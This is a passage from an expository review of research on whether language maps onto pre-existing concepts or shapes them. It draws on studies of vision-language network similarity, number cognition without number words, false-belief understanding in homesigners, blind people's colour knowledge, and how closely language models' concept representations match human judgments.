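Two vision networks, or two language models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues compared each item's nearest 1% of the collection instead of its nearest ten items, the agreement between vision and language did not change with the collection's size. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

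A further test supports this conclusion. Koepke and colleagues took photographs of 1,000 kinds of thing with detailed captions, and correlated the distances in a vision network with those in a language model. The correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the three broadest patterns of variation in each network, and fell to 0.55 when they restored the finer patterns. These finer patterns were very similar across different language models, so they weren't just noise. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100 to 250 words, which wasn't enough to close the gap.

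Better language models have matched vision networks more closely in some tests but not in others. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend no longer held for newer language models, which were better at reasoning and general knowledge but did not match vision networks more closely. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that this was partly because Wikipedia's captions were short and messy. When they used careful captions written by people, language models' scores on a general-knowledge test had a correlation of 0.66 with how closely the models matched a vision network, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 when they shortened the careful captions to a tenth of their length.

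With good captions, the overlap between vision and language rose above 30% but stayed well below the roughly 50% between two networks of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their results don't answer the objection about fine distinctions.

Other work examines how networks use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a language model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation mostly aligns the pattern formed by these directions with the corresponding pattern in a vision model. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to the activations for part of an image in a model that handles both images and text, it changed which object the second model reported there. These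 results are weaker evidence about concepts without words, because a model that describes images in words has already learned words, and an image classifier has learned human labels.

Some similarity between networks comes from their common design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training (0.86, on a scale where 1 means identical arrangements) than after it (0.61). Defenders of the mapping view could welcome a similar finding about people, because they think shared brains are part of the reason people's concepts match. But such a finding would also mean that agreement between two minds doesn't prove that either has found real divisions in the world.

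### Matching words to things by structure alone

On the mapping view, a child still has to learn which word goes with which concept. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, show that a child could in principle do this without anyone pointing at anything.

Suppose a child ranks the similarity of vehicles as speaker A does and overhears four unknown words, "dax", "wug", "blick" and "fep". From the way people use them, the child works out how similar their meanings are. From most to least similar, the pairs are dax-wug, blick-fep, dax-blick, dax-fep, wug-blick and wug-fep. "Dax" is in the first, third and fourth pairs, and only the car has those positions in speaker A's ranking, so "dax" must mean *car*. "Wug" is then *truck*, "blick" is *motorcycle* and "fep" is *bicycle*. Of the 24 ways to match the words to the vehicles, only this one fits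 the ranking perfectly.

The method is less reliable if the people who use the words think like speaker B. The correct matching then has a correlation of 0.77 with the child's own ranking, but so does a matching that gets every word wrong by swapping *car* with *motorcycle* and *truck* with *bicycle*. With so few concepts, a small difference between people can make the structure useless for matching words to concepts.

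Roads and Love tested the method on real data. They built one set of similarities from a large collection of text and another from photographs, treating concepts as similar if they appeared with similar things. Rabbits and mice, for example, both tend to appear with grass, in sentences and in pictures. They then sampled thousands of ways of matching the 434 concepts that occurred in both sets, some nearly correct and some mostly wrong.

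| Number of concepts | Correlation between how well a matching fits and how accurate it is |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

With ten concepts, about half of the wrong matchings fitted better than the correct one. With hundreds, a matching that fitted better was almost always more accurate, and small mistakes worsened the fit less than big ones. Confusing a pear with a violin worsened it about eight times as much as confusing a pear with an apple.

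So children can't easily learn their first few words from structure alone, but structure could help more as their vocabulary grows. Adding a third set of similarities, based on sounds, made the correct matching easier to identify. Choosing words that children learn early also helped. In the smallest sets, it raised the share of wrong matchings that fitted worse than the correct one from 53% to 65%.

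These results show that the information is there but not that a child could find it. There are about 10^958 ways to match 434 words to 434 concepts, and Roads and Love did not test whether a program could find the right one without being given the answer. More importantly for the dispute about words, people had already labeled the objects in the photographs. The method therefore started with objects already divided into rabbits, mice and grass, and can't show whether anyone would divide them that way without words.

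Luan Li (2025), in *Structural Alignment Across Visual and Linguistic Modalities*, looked for the same kind of match within individual people in China. Forty-nine children aged about eight or nine and 40 adults arranged pictures of familiar things, such as tools or fruit, on a board, placing those that went together close to each other. They did the same with cards showing only the written names. The average correlation between each person's two arrangements was 0.14 for household items and 0.17 for fruit and vegetables among the children, and 0.41 and 0.47 among the adults.

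Children typically learn all these words before the age of three, yet six years later they still arranged the names very differently from the pictures. If learning a name only meant attaching it to a finished concept, the two arrangements should be much the same as soon as a child knows the word. Li concludes that the relationships between concepts keep developing long after children learn the words. However, children's arrangements were also less consistent in general, especially for the names of household items. We can't tell how much of the gap is due to words without knowing how closely a child's arrangements would match if they arranged the same pictures twice.

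### Languages that divide the world differently

If words named concepts that everyone already had, we might expect translations to match closely, especially for ordinary physical things. Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan (2020) tested this in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. For 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, they compared which other words were close to each one in text. If the word for *dog* is close to the words for *cat* and *lead* in one language, but to the words for *sheep* and *wolf* in another, the two words for *dog* are poorly aligned.

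Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships aligned best across languages. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned much less well. The weaker alignment for natural kinds is a problem for the mapping view, because animals and plants are the best candidates for kinds that people recognize without help from words. Languages also aligned better if they were more closely related, or if their speakers lived closer together or had more similar cultures.

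But the words that tend to appear around a word in text are not the same as the concept it expresses. Speakers of two languages could recognize exactly the same animals as dogs, even if one group writes mostly about dogs as pets and the other about dogs that herd. Number words may align well across languages simply because people everywhere use them in the same orderly system.

In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues found direct evidence that people can name things differently while thinking of them in much the same way. They showed 60 household containers, such as bottles and jars, to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups grouped the containers quite differently by name but agreed closely on how similar the containers were. This is one of the strongest results for the mapping view. It means that differences between vocabularies, such as those Malt and Majid describe for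 cups and glasses, don't automatically carry over to how people see the objects.

The talp experiments and the networks trained on identical pictures are stronger evidence for the shaping view. In both, labels increased agreement even though learners with and without them saw the same things. Shared surroundings therefore don't produce all the agreement that is possible, though the gain from labels was small among people.

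### Where the two views predict different results

The mapping view works best for things whose properties usually occur together. An animal with feathers almost always has a beak and two legs, so a learner who ignores any one of these can still recognize a bird. Learners with similar senses are likely to find such a group whether or not they have a name for it. The photographs and captions also support the mapping view most strongly for broad categories.

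The shaping view is more plausible where properties vary gradually or where several groupings would be equally useful. For example, there is no clear boundary between cups and mugs. The view is also more plausible for concepts like *democracy*, whose examples look nothing alike, and perhaps for exact numbers, which people may struggle to track without number words. It is less clear whether the view fits family relationships. Everyone has a mother, which could explain why kinship words align so well across languages, but nobody can see that a person is someone's aunt.

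An experiment could test the mapping view against the shaping view by teaching two groups different names for the same shapes, which change gradually from round to square. One group would learn names that divide the range a third of the way along, and the other would learn names that divide it two-thirds of the way along. Later, without hearing any names, both groups would arrange new shapes and try to recognize shapes they had seen before. The two groups should perform alike if the mapping view is right. Under the shaping view, each group should treat shapes on either side of its own boundary as more different and confuse them less often.

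A third and fourth group could learn the same two boundaries from musical tones. If these groups differed from each other as much as the groups that learned names, then learning the same division would matter rather than hearing words. The experiment could also use shapes that already fall into two obvious clusters. The mapping view would gain support if names didn't change how people saw those clusters, and it would be seriously weakened if people who learned conflicting names came to see even those clusters differently.

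## What can people learn from words that experience alone does not give them?

Experimenters can teach adults new words for unfamiliar shapes, but they can't raise a child without language to see which concepts fail to develop. They have to study people who already lack either the words or the experience. Some languages have no words for exact numbers, and some deaf people grow up without learning any language. People born blind, by contrast, hear others talk about colours they have never seen.

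### Matching objects without number words

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, numbered fewer than 200 in the early 2000s. Gordon (2004) reported in *Numerical Cognition Without Words* that they had words for roughly one, roughly two and many, and didn't count beyond that. He tested seven adults, though most of his data came from four men. In most of the tasks, he laid out some objects and asked the person to put down the same number of batteries.

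People did well with up to two or three objects. With more, their accuracy depended on the task. When matching a plain row of batteries, they were right about three-quarters of the time, even with the longest rows. In harder versions, such as matching a row that ran at right angles to their own, they got none of the largest sets right. Gordon also hid a sweet in a box with some fish drawn on the lid, then brought the box out beside another that had one fish more or fewer. Even when the choice was between three fish and four, people rarely did better than guessing.

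On average, though, the Pirahã's answers were almost exactly right, and they varied by about 15% of the number of objects, much like college students' estimates. For a set of eight, that is a typical error of 1.2 objects. If the errors follow a bell curve, a person will give the exact answer about 60% of the time for four objects and about a third of the time for eight. So the Pirahã could understand the task, estimate as well as a student, and still get most of the large sets wrong. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities even as small as four or five. He called this a rare case of language determining what its speakers can think.

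Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, found that Pirahã may not even have a word for "one". When the researchers added spools of thread one at a time, everyone used the word *hói* for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so it probably means something like "few". The researchers then asked 14 adults to match sets of spools with balloons.

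| How the researchers presented the spools | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| In an evenly spaced row | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| In a row with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| In a row pointing away from the person | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| In a row, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The first result contradicts Gordon's. Frank and colleagues suspect that the results differ because his batteries rolled on an uneven surface, while their spools stayed put on a flat table. They argue that the Pirahã must understand that one object more or less spoils a match, since otherwise they would have settled for a rough one. On this account, people can have the idea of an exact quantity without number words. The words are a "cognitive technology" that lets people keep a quantity in mind when they can no longer see the objects or can't line them up.

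But a person can succeed at the easiest task by putting one balloon next to each spool, without any idea how many there are. Frank and colleagues admit this, and don't claim that the Pirahã can represent the size of a large set. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* notes more general doubts about the study from other specialists. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene expressed disbelief, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised the possibility of experimental bias.

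If number words are a tool, people who have them should do badly when they can't use them. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, found that when English speakers are prevented from counting, they match the number of objects much as the Pirahã do.

The Pirahã differ from English speakers in far more than vocabulary, so *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) compares adults within one group, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who vary in how high they can count. The researchers gave 30 of them a simple matching task and estimated the point at which each person switched from exact answers to approximate ones. People were exact only within the range they could count. This is better evidence than a comparison between distant cultures, although people who can count higher may also have had more schooling or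 more practice with exact amounts.

Children can also work with exact numbers without having words for them. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of Aboriginal Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for high exact numbers. They did as well on exact-number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Melbourne children mostly relied on language, while the Aboriginal children used the spatial arrangement of the objects.

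Researchers can also be wrong about which words a language has. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Awetý has a conventional counting system with twenty number expressions, although earlier accounts gave it only five or ten. This error is less of a concern for the Pirahã, because Frank and colleagues tested the supposed number words directly.

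### Handling money without a language

The Pirahã have few occasions to count exactly, which could explain their errors just as well as their lack of number words does. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, therefore studied people who lacked number words but lived among people who count. The participants were four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned neither Spanish nor a sign language. Such people are called homesigners because they communicate with their hearing relatives through gestures they invented. All four had jobs and used money. They could, for example, compare nine 10-unit coins with a 100-unit note, though one did not reliably score above chance on every money task.

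The homesigners readily held up fingers to report how many things they saw on a card. They made mistakes only on cards with five or more things, but those mistakes brought their accuracy on all cards with more than three down to 44%, even when they could look for as long as they liked. In a set of matching tasks, they got 93% right with up to three objects and 33% with more. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school got 91% right on sets of more than three, and deaf users of American Sign Language got 94%, so neither deafness nor a lack of schooling explains the difference.

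Another task tested whether the homesigners knew that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put some objects in a box and held up fingers to show how many. She then stirred the objects, doubled them, took one out or put it back, and asked how many there were now. When the number hadn't changed, the homesigners repeated the original gesture 97% of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated the gesture, and they nearly always adjusted it in the right direction. They understood that the box held an exact number of objects, but had no dependable way to work out what that number was.

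The homesigners also failed to use some methods that seem obvious to people who count. None of them lined up their own chips with the experimenter's. Instead, they matched the experimenter's chips to their fingers and then matched their own chips to those fingers, which helped but still left many errors. When the experimenter knocked several times on a homesigner's fist and asked for the same number of knocks back, none of them used their fingers to keep track.

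Living among people who count is therefore not enough for someone to learn exact numbers. But the homesigners lacked a whole language, so Spaepen and colleagues can't say which part of it matters. It could be the counting routine or having a stable symbol for each number, in which case tally marks or an abacus might work just as well. Learning language late may also affect people's understanding of number in other ways. Santos, Brownell and colleagues (2023), in *Language experience matters for the emergence of early numerical concepts*, studied deaf preschoolers whose hearing parents didn't sign. These children were worse than hearing children even at telling which quantities differ, a task that requires no number words.

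This is a problem for the mapping view, which implies that people have a concept of seven before they learn the word. Frank and colleagues are probably right that the general idea of an exact quantity doesn't come from number words. But someone who can't reliably treat seven knocks and seven chips as the same number does not have a concept of seven, and people seem to get that concept from number words or something that serves the same purpose.

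### Knowing that someone else is wrong

We mostly find out what people believe from what they say, because we can see their actions but not their beliefs. A person who grows up without language might therefore have trouble understanding that other people can have false beliefs.

Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested false belief understanding with almost no words in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. In one test, a participant opened a matchbox to light a candle and found a key inside. A second person who had not seen this then arrived, and the participant won a little money for correctly predicting whether the newcomer would match the box with the candle or with a padlock. The right answer is the candle, because the newcomer expects matches. In the other test, participants had discovered that the four biscuits on one plate were fake, and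 had to predict whether a newcomer would prefer that plate to one with two real biscuits.

| Participants who predicted correctly | Fake biscuits | Key in the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First users of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The second group had helped create a new sign language as children, after a special school in Managua brought them together. Everyone who failed gave the answer that matched what they themselves knew. They had no trouble with outdated information itself. When the experimenter photographed a toy duck, laid the developing picture face down and replaced the duck with a truck, everybody knew that the picture would show the duck.

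These groups are very small. Seven of the 18 people passed the biscuit test, and a random choice of seven would leave out all four homesigners about one time in nine. Half of the Spanish speakers also failed the test, so having a language from birth doesn't guarantee success.

Studies of children strengthen the case. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children who learn language late also come to understand false beliefs late, even on tests that use minimal language. Children do better if they have larger vocabularies and if they understand sentences in which one clause reports a thought, such as "she thinks that the box is empty". Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found a similar pattern among the Nicaraguan signers. The first signers used fewer verbs for mental states than the younger ones who learned from them, and did worse on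 false-belief tests. Pyers and Senghas argue that the first signers improved over two years as they met more of these verbs. However, Gagne and Coppola report that five of their six signers had taken the minimal-language test about ten years earlier and had not improved on it.

Defenders of the mapping view can reply that the concept was already there. *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* argues that social experience helps people use concepts of mental states but does not create them, so someone who has had few conversations has had little practice using them. Both sides have trouble explaining a finding by Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024). In *False belief understanding in deaf children*, they report that children with cochlear implants did better than chance on a false-belief story told in words, but not on two tests without words. If language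 had given these children a general understanding of belief, they should have passed all three. They may have learned to follow a story's description of a character's thoughts but not yet to work out those thoughts for themselves.

### What blind people know about how things look

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to rank animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed, except about colour. There were smaller differences on the other tasks. For example, everyone ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

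Blind people can learn what animals look like in two ways: by remembering what sighted people tell them, or by inferring it from other things they know. Someone told that an unfamiliar animal is a land mammal, for example, can infer that it has legs. Kim and colleagues think inference matters more, because the blind people they tested did worst on colour, which sighted people find easier to put into words than shape or texture. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

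This argument assumes that sighted people mention the colours of animals. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) deny this in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. People have little reason to tell one another that elephants are grey. If Ostarek and colleagues are right, blind people may have trouble with animal colours only because nobody told them. Their trouble would then not show how well they remember what they do hear.

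A later experiment supports inference more clearly because it ruled out memory. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) described invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and asked how likely another of the same kind was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers. Nobody could have told the participants the answers, since the objects don't exist, so they must have relied on a general understanding of why things have the colours they do.

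Blind people also share many associations with colour words. Most agree that red is hot and blue is cold, although they agree with one another somewhat less than sighted people do (0.35 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) looked for these associations in ordinary text. They used a program that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words it appears with. Suppose "hot" is (3, 1) and "cold" is (1, 3). Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives (2, −2), the direction from cold to hot. We can score words along this direction as we scored the toy network's car and truck for carrying cargo. If "red" is (4, 2), it scores 4 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = 4, on the hot side, and if "blue" is (2, 4), it scores 2 × 2 + 4 × (−2) = −4, on the cold side.

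Scores of this kind predicted the ratings of both blind and sighted people, so a listener could pick up the associations from language. But blind people may have learned them another way. Someone who has felt the heat of a fire and heard that fires are red could connect red with heat without ever hearing red described as hot.

A blind person can learn a lot about blue, but neither talk nor inference seems to teach them what it looks like. Talk could fill other gaps. Anyone could tell a blind person how a bear compares with a cow, for example, but the subject rarely comes up. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share a good deal of knowledge about things but differ in the fine details, most of all for animals, which blind people described with fewer perceptual features.

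People can also know a fact about things without using it to group them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. They had learned that strawberries are red, but this didn't make strawberries more like tomatoes to them. Apparently, people can learn about a feature from words without that feature mattering much to their concept of the thing.

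### Can people think without language?

In a 2024 *Nature* article, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that thought does not depend on language. They cite brain scans showing that a network of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds when people hear or read sentences but not when they work with numbers, watch what others are doing or consider what others believe. They also cite studies of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia can barely understand or produce a sentence but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems.

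Lupyan and colleagues reply that this evidence is about adults who learned a language long ago. Language could help people develop an ability that they later use without it, just as someone who learned chess from a book can keep playing without the book. They point out that aphasia seems to leave people's understanding of other minds largely intact, while people who never had a language have trouble with this understanding, as we would expect if language matters for acquiring the ability but not for using it. They also expect skilled language use to settle into its own brain areas with practice, so finding separate areas in an adult is weak evidence about how the adult's other abilities developed.

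The reply explains how both sets of findings could be true, but half of its evidence comes from research on deaf people with little or no language. There were only four homesigners, and they had also missed school and lacked a community that shared their gestures. A better test would be to follow homesigners who start learning a full sign language as adults and check whether they come to understand false beliefs as they learn to talk about them.

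Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on some reasoning problems that contain no words, and had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. The trouble with colour fits the idea that words help people pick out one feature and ignore the rest. But brain damage is seldom limited to one ability, and an injury that destroys language may also harm neighbouring areas that reasoning depends on.

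The two sides agree more about number than their general claims suggest. Fedorenko and Gibson worked on the Pirahã study that described number words as a technology, and Gibson and Piantadosi worked on the study that linked the Tsimane's grasp of exact numbers to how high they could count. The chess comparison also fits number least well. English speakers who are temporarily unable to count match objects like people who never learned to count, so number words must help during the task and not only in childhood. This need not conflict with the brain scans, because reciting "five, six, seven" under one's breath may not use the areas that respond to sentences.

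## Which human meanings do language models recover from text?

People born blind learn about colours from what others say, but they can also draw on their other senses. A language model trained only on text can learn only from other people's words. If it still learns roughly what people mean by "truck" or "justice", then much of human meaning must be recoverable from text.

People's concepts differ, so a model often has no single human meaning to match. A better standard is whether the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Many studies therefore report a human ceiling, which is how well one person or group matches another on the same test.

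### Why predicting text could teach meanings

Suppose that only two words ever follow "The truck was carrying" or "The car was carrying". After "truck", the next word is "gravel" 90% of the time and "passengers" 10% of the time. After "car", the percentages are reversed. A model that treats trucks and cars alike can do no better than giving each word a probability of one half. If we measure error as the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, this model's error is 1 bit. A model that distinguishes trucks from cars gives the likelier word a probability of 0.9, which lowers the error to about 0.47 bits.

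Training adjusts a network to reduce this error, which pushes the network to distinguish trucks from cars. Representing the fact that trucks carry cargo also helps the network predict how sentences about loading, overtaking and low bridges continue. The network can improve many predictions by representing this one feature, instead of learning separately which words follow "truck" in each kind of sentence.

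By the same reasoning, a model might miss facts that people seldom write, such as that elephants are grey, because it gains little from learning them. The model in the example might also lack anything like the sound of gravel sliding off a truck, since it can predict "gravel" by knowing only how trucks and cars differ in text.

According to Lupyan and colleagues, text should contain many useful distinctions because a vocabulary is a store of abstractions that many people built up together. Hardly anyone could invent number words alone, but most people learn them easily once their community has them, and every language contains thousands of such abstractions. A model trained on text benefits from this work without having to repeat it. Lupyan and colleagues add that models also pick up some abilities that researchers had thought were prerequisites for learning a language, such as working out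 what a speaker implies.

This makes it plausible that models recover some human meanings, but leaves open how many and how accurately. Lupyan and colleagues say that the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks without language would struggle to understand other minds and to draw analogies, but don't report such a comparison. Models also train on vastly more text than anyone could read, so a child who has only words to go on may not be able to learn a meaning that a model can extract from text.

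### Working out a concept from its description

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied models trained only to predict text. They showed a model examples of descriptions paired with their words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

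To check that the model wasn't just looking up words, the researchers gave it an example that paired a description with a false name, such as a random string of letters, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false name. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, it switched to the real word. They conclude that the model infers a concept from its relationships to other concepts. A simpler explanation is that the extra examples showed that the task called for ordinary English words.

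Comparisons with people are more informative. Xu, Zhang and colleagues had the model read a description of a concept and treated its resulting activations as its representation of that concept. They then used the distances between representations to predict people's judgments. They also tried FastText, an older program that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | Human ceiling |
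|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words | 0.78 | 0.46 | not given |
| Same choice as people of the odd one out of three objects | 52% | 43% | 68% |
| Object placed in the right broad category | 91% | 78% | not given |
| Typical correlation with ratings such as an animal's speed | 0.82 | not given | 0.95 |

The odd-one-out test is the hardest to pass by memorizing facts, because the right answer depends on which objects appear together. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, milk may go with the wine instead. People made their choices from photographs, while the model had only descriptions. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and the model scored a little more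 than halfway between that rate and the human ceiling. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

The researchers tested 66 other models in the same way. Models that were good at naming concepts arranged them similarly, while weaker models differed from the good ones and from each other. Models whose arrangements were closer to LLaMA3-70B's also tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.83. The good models' similarity could mean that there is one good way to arrange concepts, but it could also be because the models learned from similar text.

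Xu, Zhang and colleagues also used LLaMA3-70B's representations to predict the brain activity of three people looking at photographs. The predictions worked across much of the visual system. But in the areas that process an image first, representations based on human similarity judgments captured information missing from the model's representations, which fits the model's trouble with colour and texture. These predictions are weak evidence that the model has human concepts, because language models also predict visual activity in macaques.

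### Colours and sounds without eyes or ears

We would least expect a reader to learn about things like colours, sounds and tastes from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), the researchers asked three GPT models from OpenAI to rate how similar pairs of them are. For example, they gave a model the computer codes for two colours, along with three pairs that people had already rated, and asked it to rate the similarity of the two colours between 0 and 1.

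| What the models compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Musical pitches | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness of tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Tastes | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For pitches and consonants, the researchers collected new data that the models could not have seen in training. When they split the people into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.90 for pitches and 0.46 for consonants. So GPT-4 matched people about as well as people matched one another on these two tests.

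Some of these results are less surprising than they look. A colour code such as FF0000 specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit, so a model can judge many colour similarities by comparing the numbers. Treating tones with closer numbers as more similar would also work well for loudness, but it would not be enough for pitch, because people hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together. GPT-4's ratings showed the same jump at the octave, and its explanations mentioned octaves. But any introduction to music theory describes octaves, so this shows that the model can apply what people have written about hearing, not that it has anything like the experience of hearing a note.

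Marjieh and colleagues also had GPT-4 name 330 colours in English and Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 made this distinction when it named the same colour codes in Russian. Its main name was *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. GPT-4 had therefore learned something about where Russian speakers divide the two blues, though its boundary was slightly different. It was further off with "turquoise", its most common English name for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for English speakers.

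### Weaker matches for the senses and the body

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the results with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people. Seven scales covered general properties, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind. Six covered the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. The other five covered actions with different parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

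The researchers compared how closely a model agreed with individual people and how closely those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Training data | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
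| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Every model matched people better on the general scales than on the senses or actions, but the size of the gap for the senses depended on the measure. When the researchers compared how similar whole words were across all the scales of one kind, the two ChatGPT models' correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, and about 0.2 lower for actions. For the two Google models, the correlation was about 0.24 lower for the senses than for the general scales, and no worse for actions than for the senses.

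These models are now several generations old, and GPT-4's lead suggests that newer models could do better. Further training might also close part of the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a finding that models rate the sensory side of words better after training on some of the human ratings. A model that improves this way has learned more about how people answer such questions, but it still has no sensory experience.

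### Robins, penguins and compression

People see some members of a category as better examples than others. Most think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models group items into the same categories as people and agree with them on which members are most typical. They compared human judgments of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from classic psychology experiments, with the internal representations of more than 40 models.

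The researchers used a standard clustering program to sort each model's representations into as many groups as people used. They scored how well these groups matched people's categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Models averaged about 0.55 at their best-scoring layer. Model size made little difference, as BERT, which has 340 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger.

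To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's representation of "bird" was closer to that of "robin" than to that of "penguin". The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word, and about 0.4 for the best of the others. The researchers conclude that models capture the boundaries between categories but miss the finer structure inside them.

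These low typicality correlations seem to contradict the correlations of around 0.8 that Xu, Zhang and colleagues found for properties like speed and size. One reason may be that the typicality figures come from the model's input layer, which represents each word without context, so "bat" has the same representation whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used activations from after a model had read a whole description. Another reason may be that people use "bird", the name of a whole category, in different sentences from "robin", so the distance between the two words may be a poor measure of how typical robins are. Typicality is therefore hard to recover from the isolated word, but the model may still have that information.

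Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress their categories more efficiently than people do. They add together two quantities, and a lower total counts as more efficient. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group:

score = [log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*] + spread

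Here *N* is the number of items and *n* is the size of each group.

Suppose a network arranges vehicles only by size, with the truck at 0, the car at 2, the motorcycle at 3 and the bicycle at 4.5. People, however, group the three with engines and leave the bicycle by itself.

| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: truck, car and motorcycle / bicycle | 0.81 | 1.17 | 1.98 |
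| Clustering program: truck and car / motorcycle and bicycle | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.78 |

People's grouping gets the worse score because the network's line doesn't account for engines. The formula requires a position for every item, but the classic experiments recorded only categories and ratings, so the positions have to come from the model. The clustering program also looks for groups with a small spread. The model's groups therefore have a large advantage, both in this example and in the study, where Shani and colleagues found that they scored better than people's categories in every comparison. This result is weak evidence about whether people or models compress more, but it does confirm that people's categories depend partly on properties that the models' distances don't reflect.

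### What comes to mind for "justice"

All these tests specify what the model should rate or compare. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) instead asked 21 models to list anything they associated with an abstract word. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. The researchers wanted to know whether models ground abstract words as people do, by connecting their meanings to perception, action, feeling or social experience.

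In an earlier study, people listed properties for 296 German words. The researchers repeated it with language models, using English translations of 293 of the words. Each model listed four properties per word, ten times. Another model then sorted the properties into four types: perception and action, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. For each type, the researchers correlated the model's share of properties with people's share across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. A model scores high only if it mentions feelings, for example, for the same words as people do, rather than just equally often overall.

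| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 236 other abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

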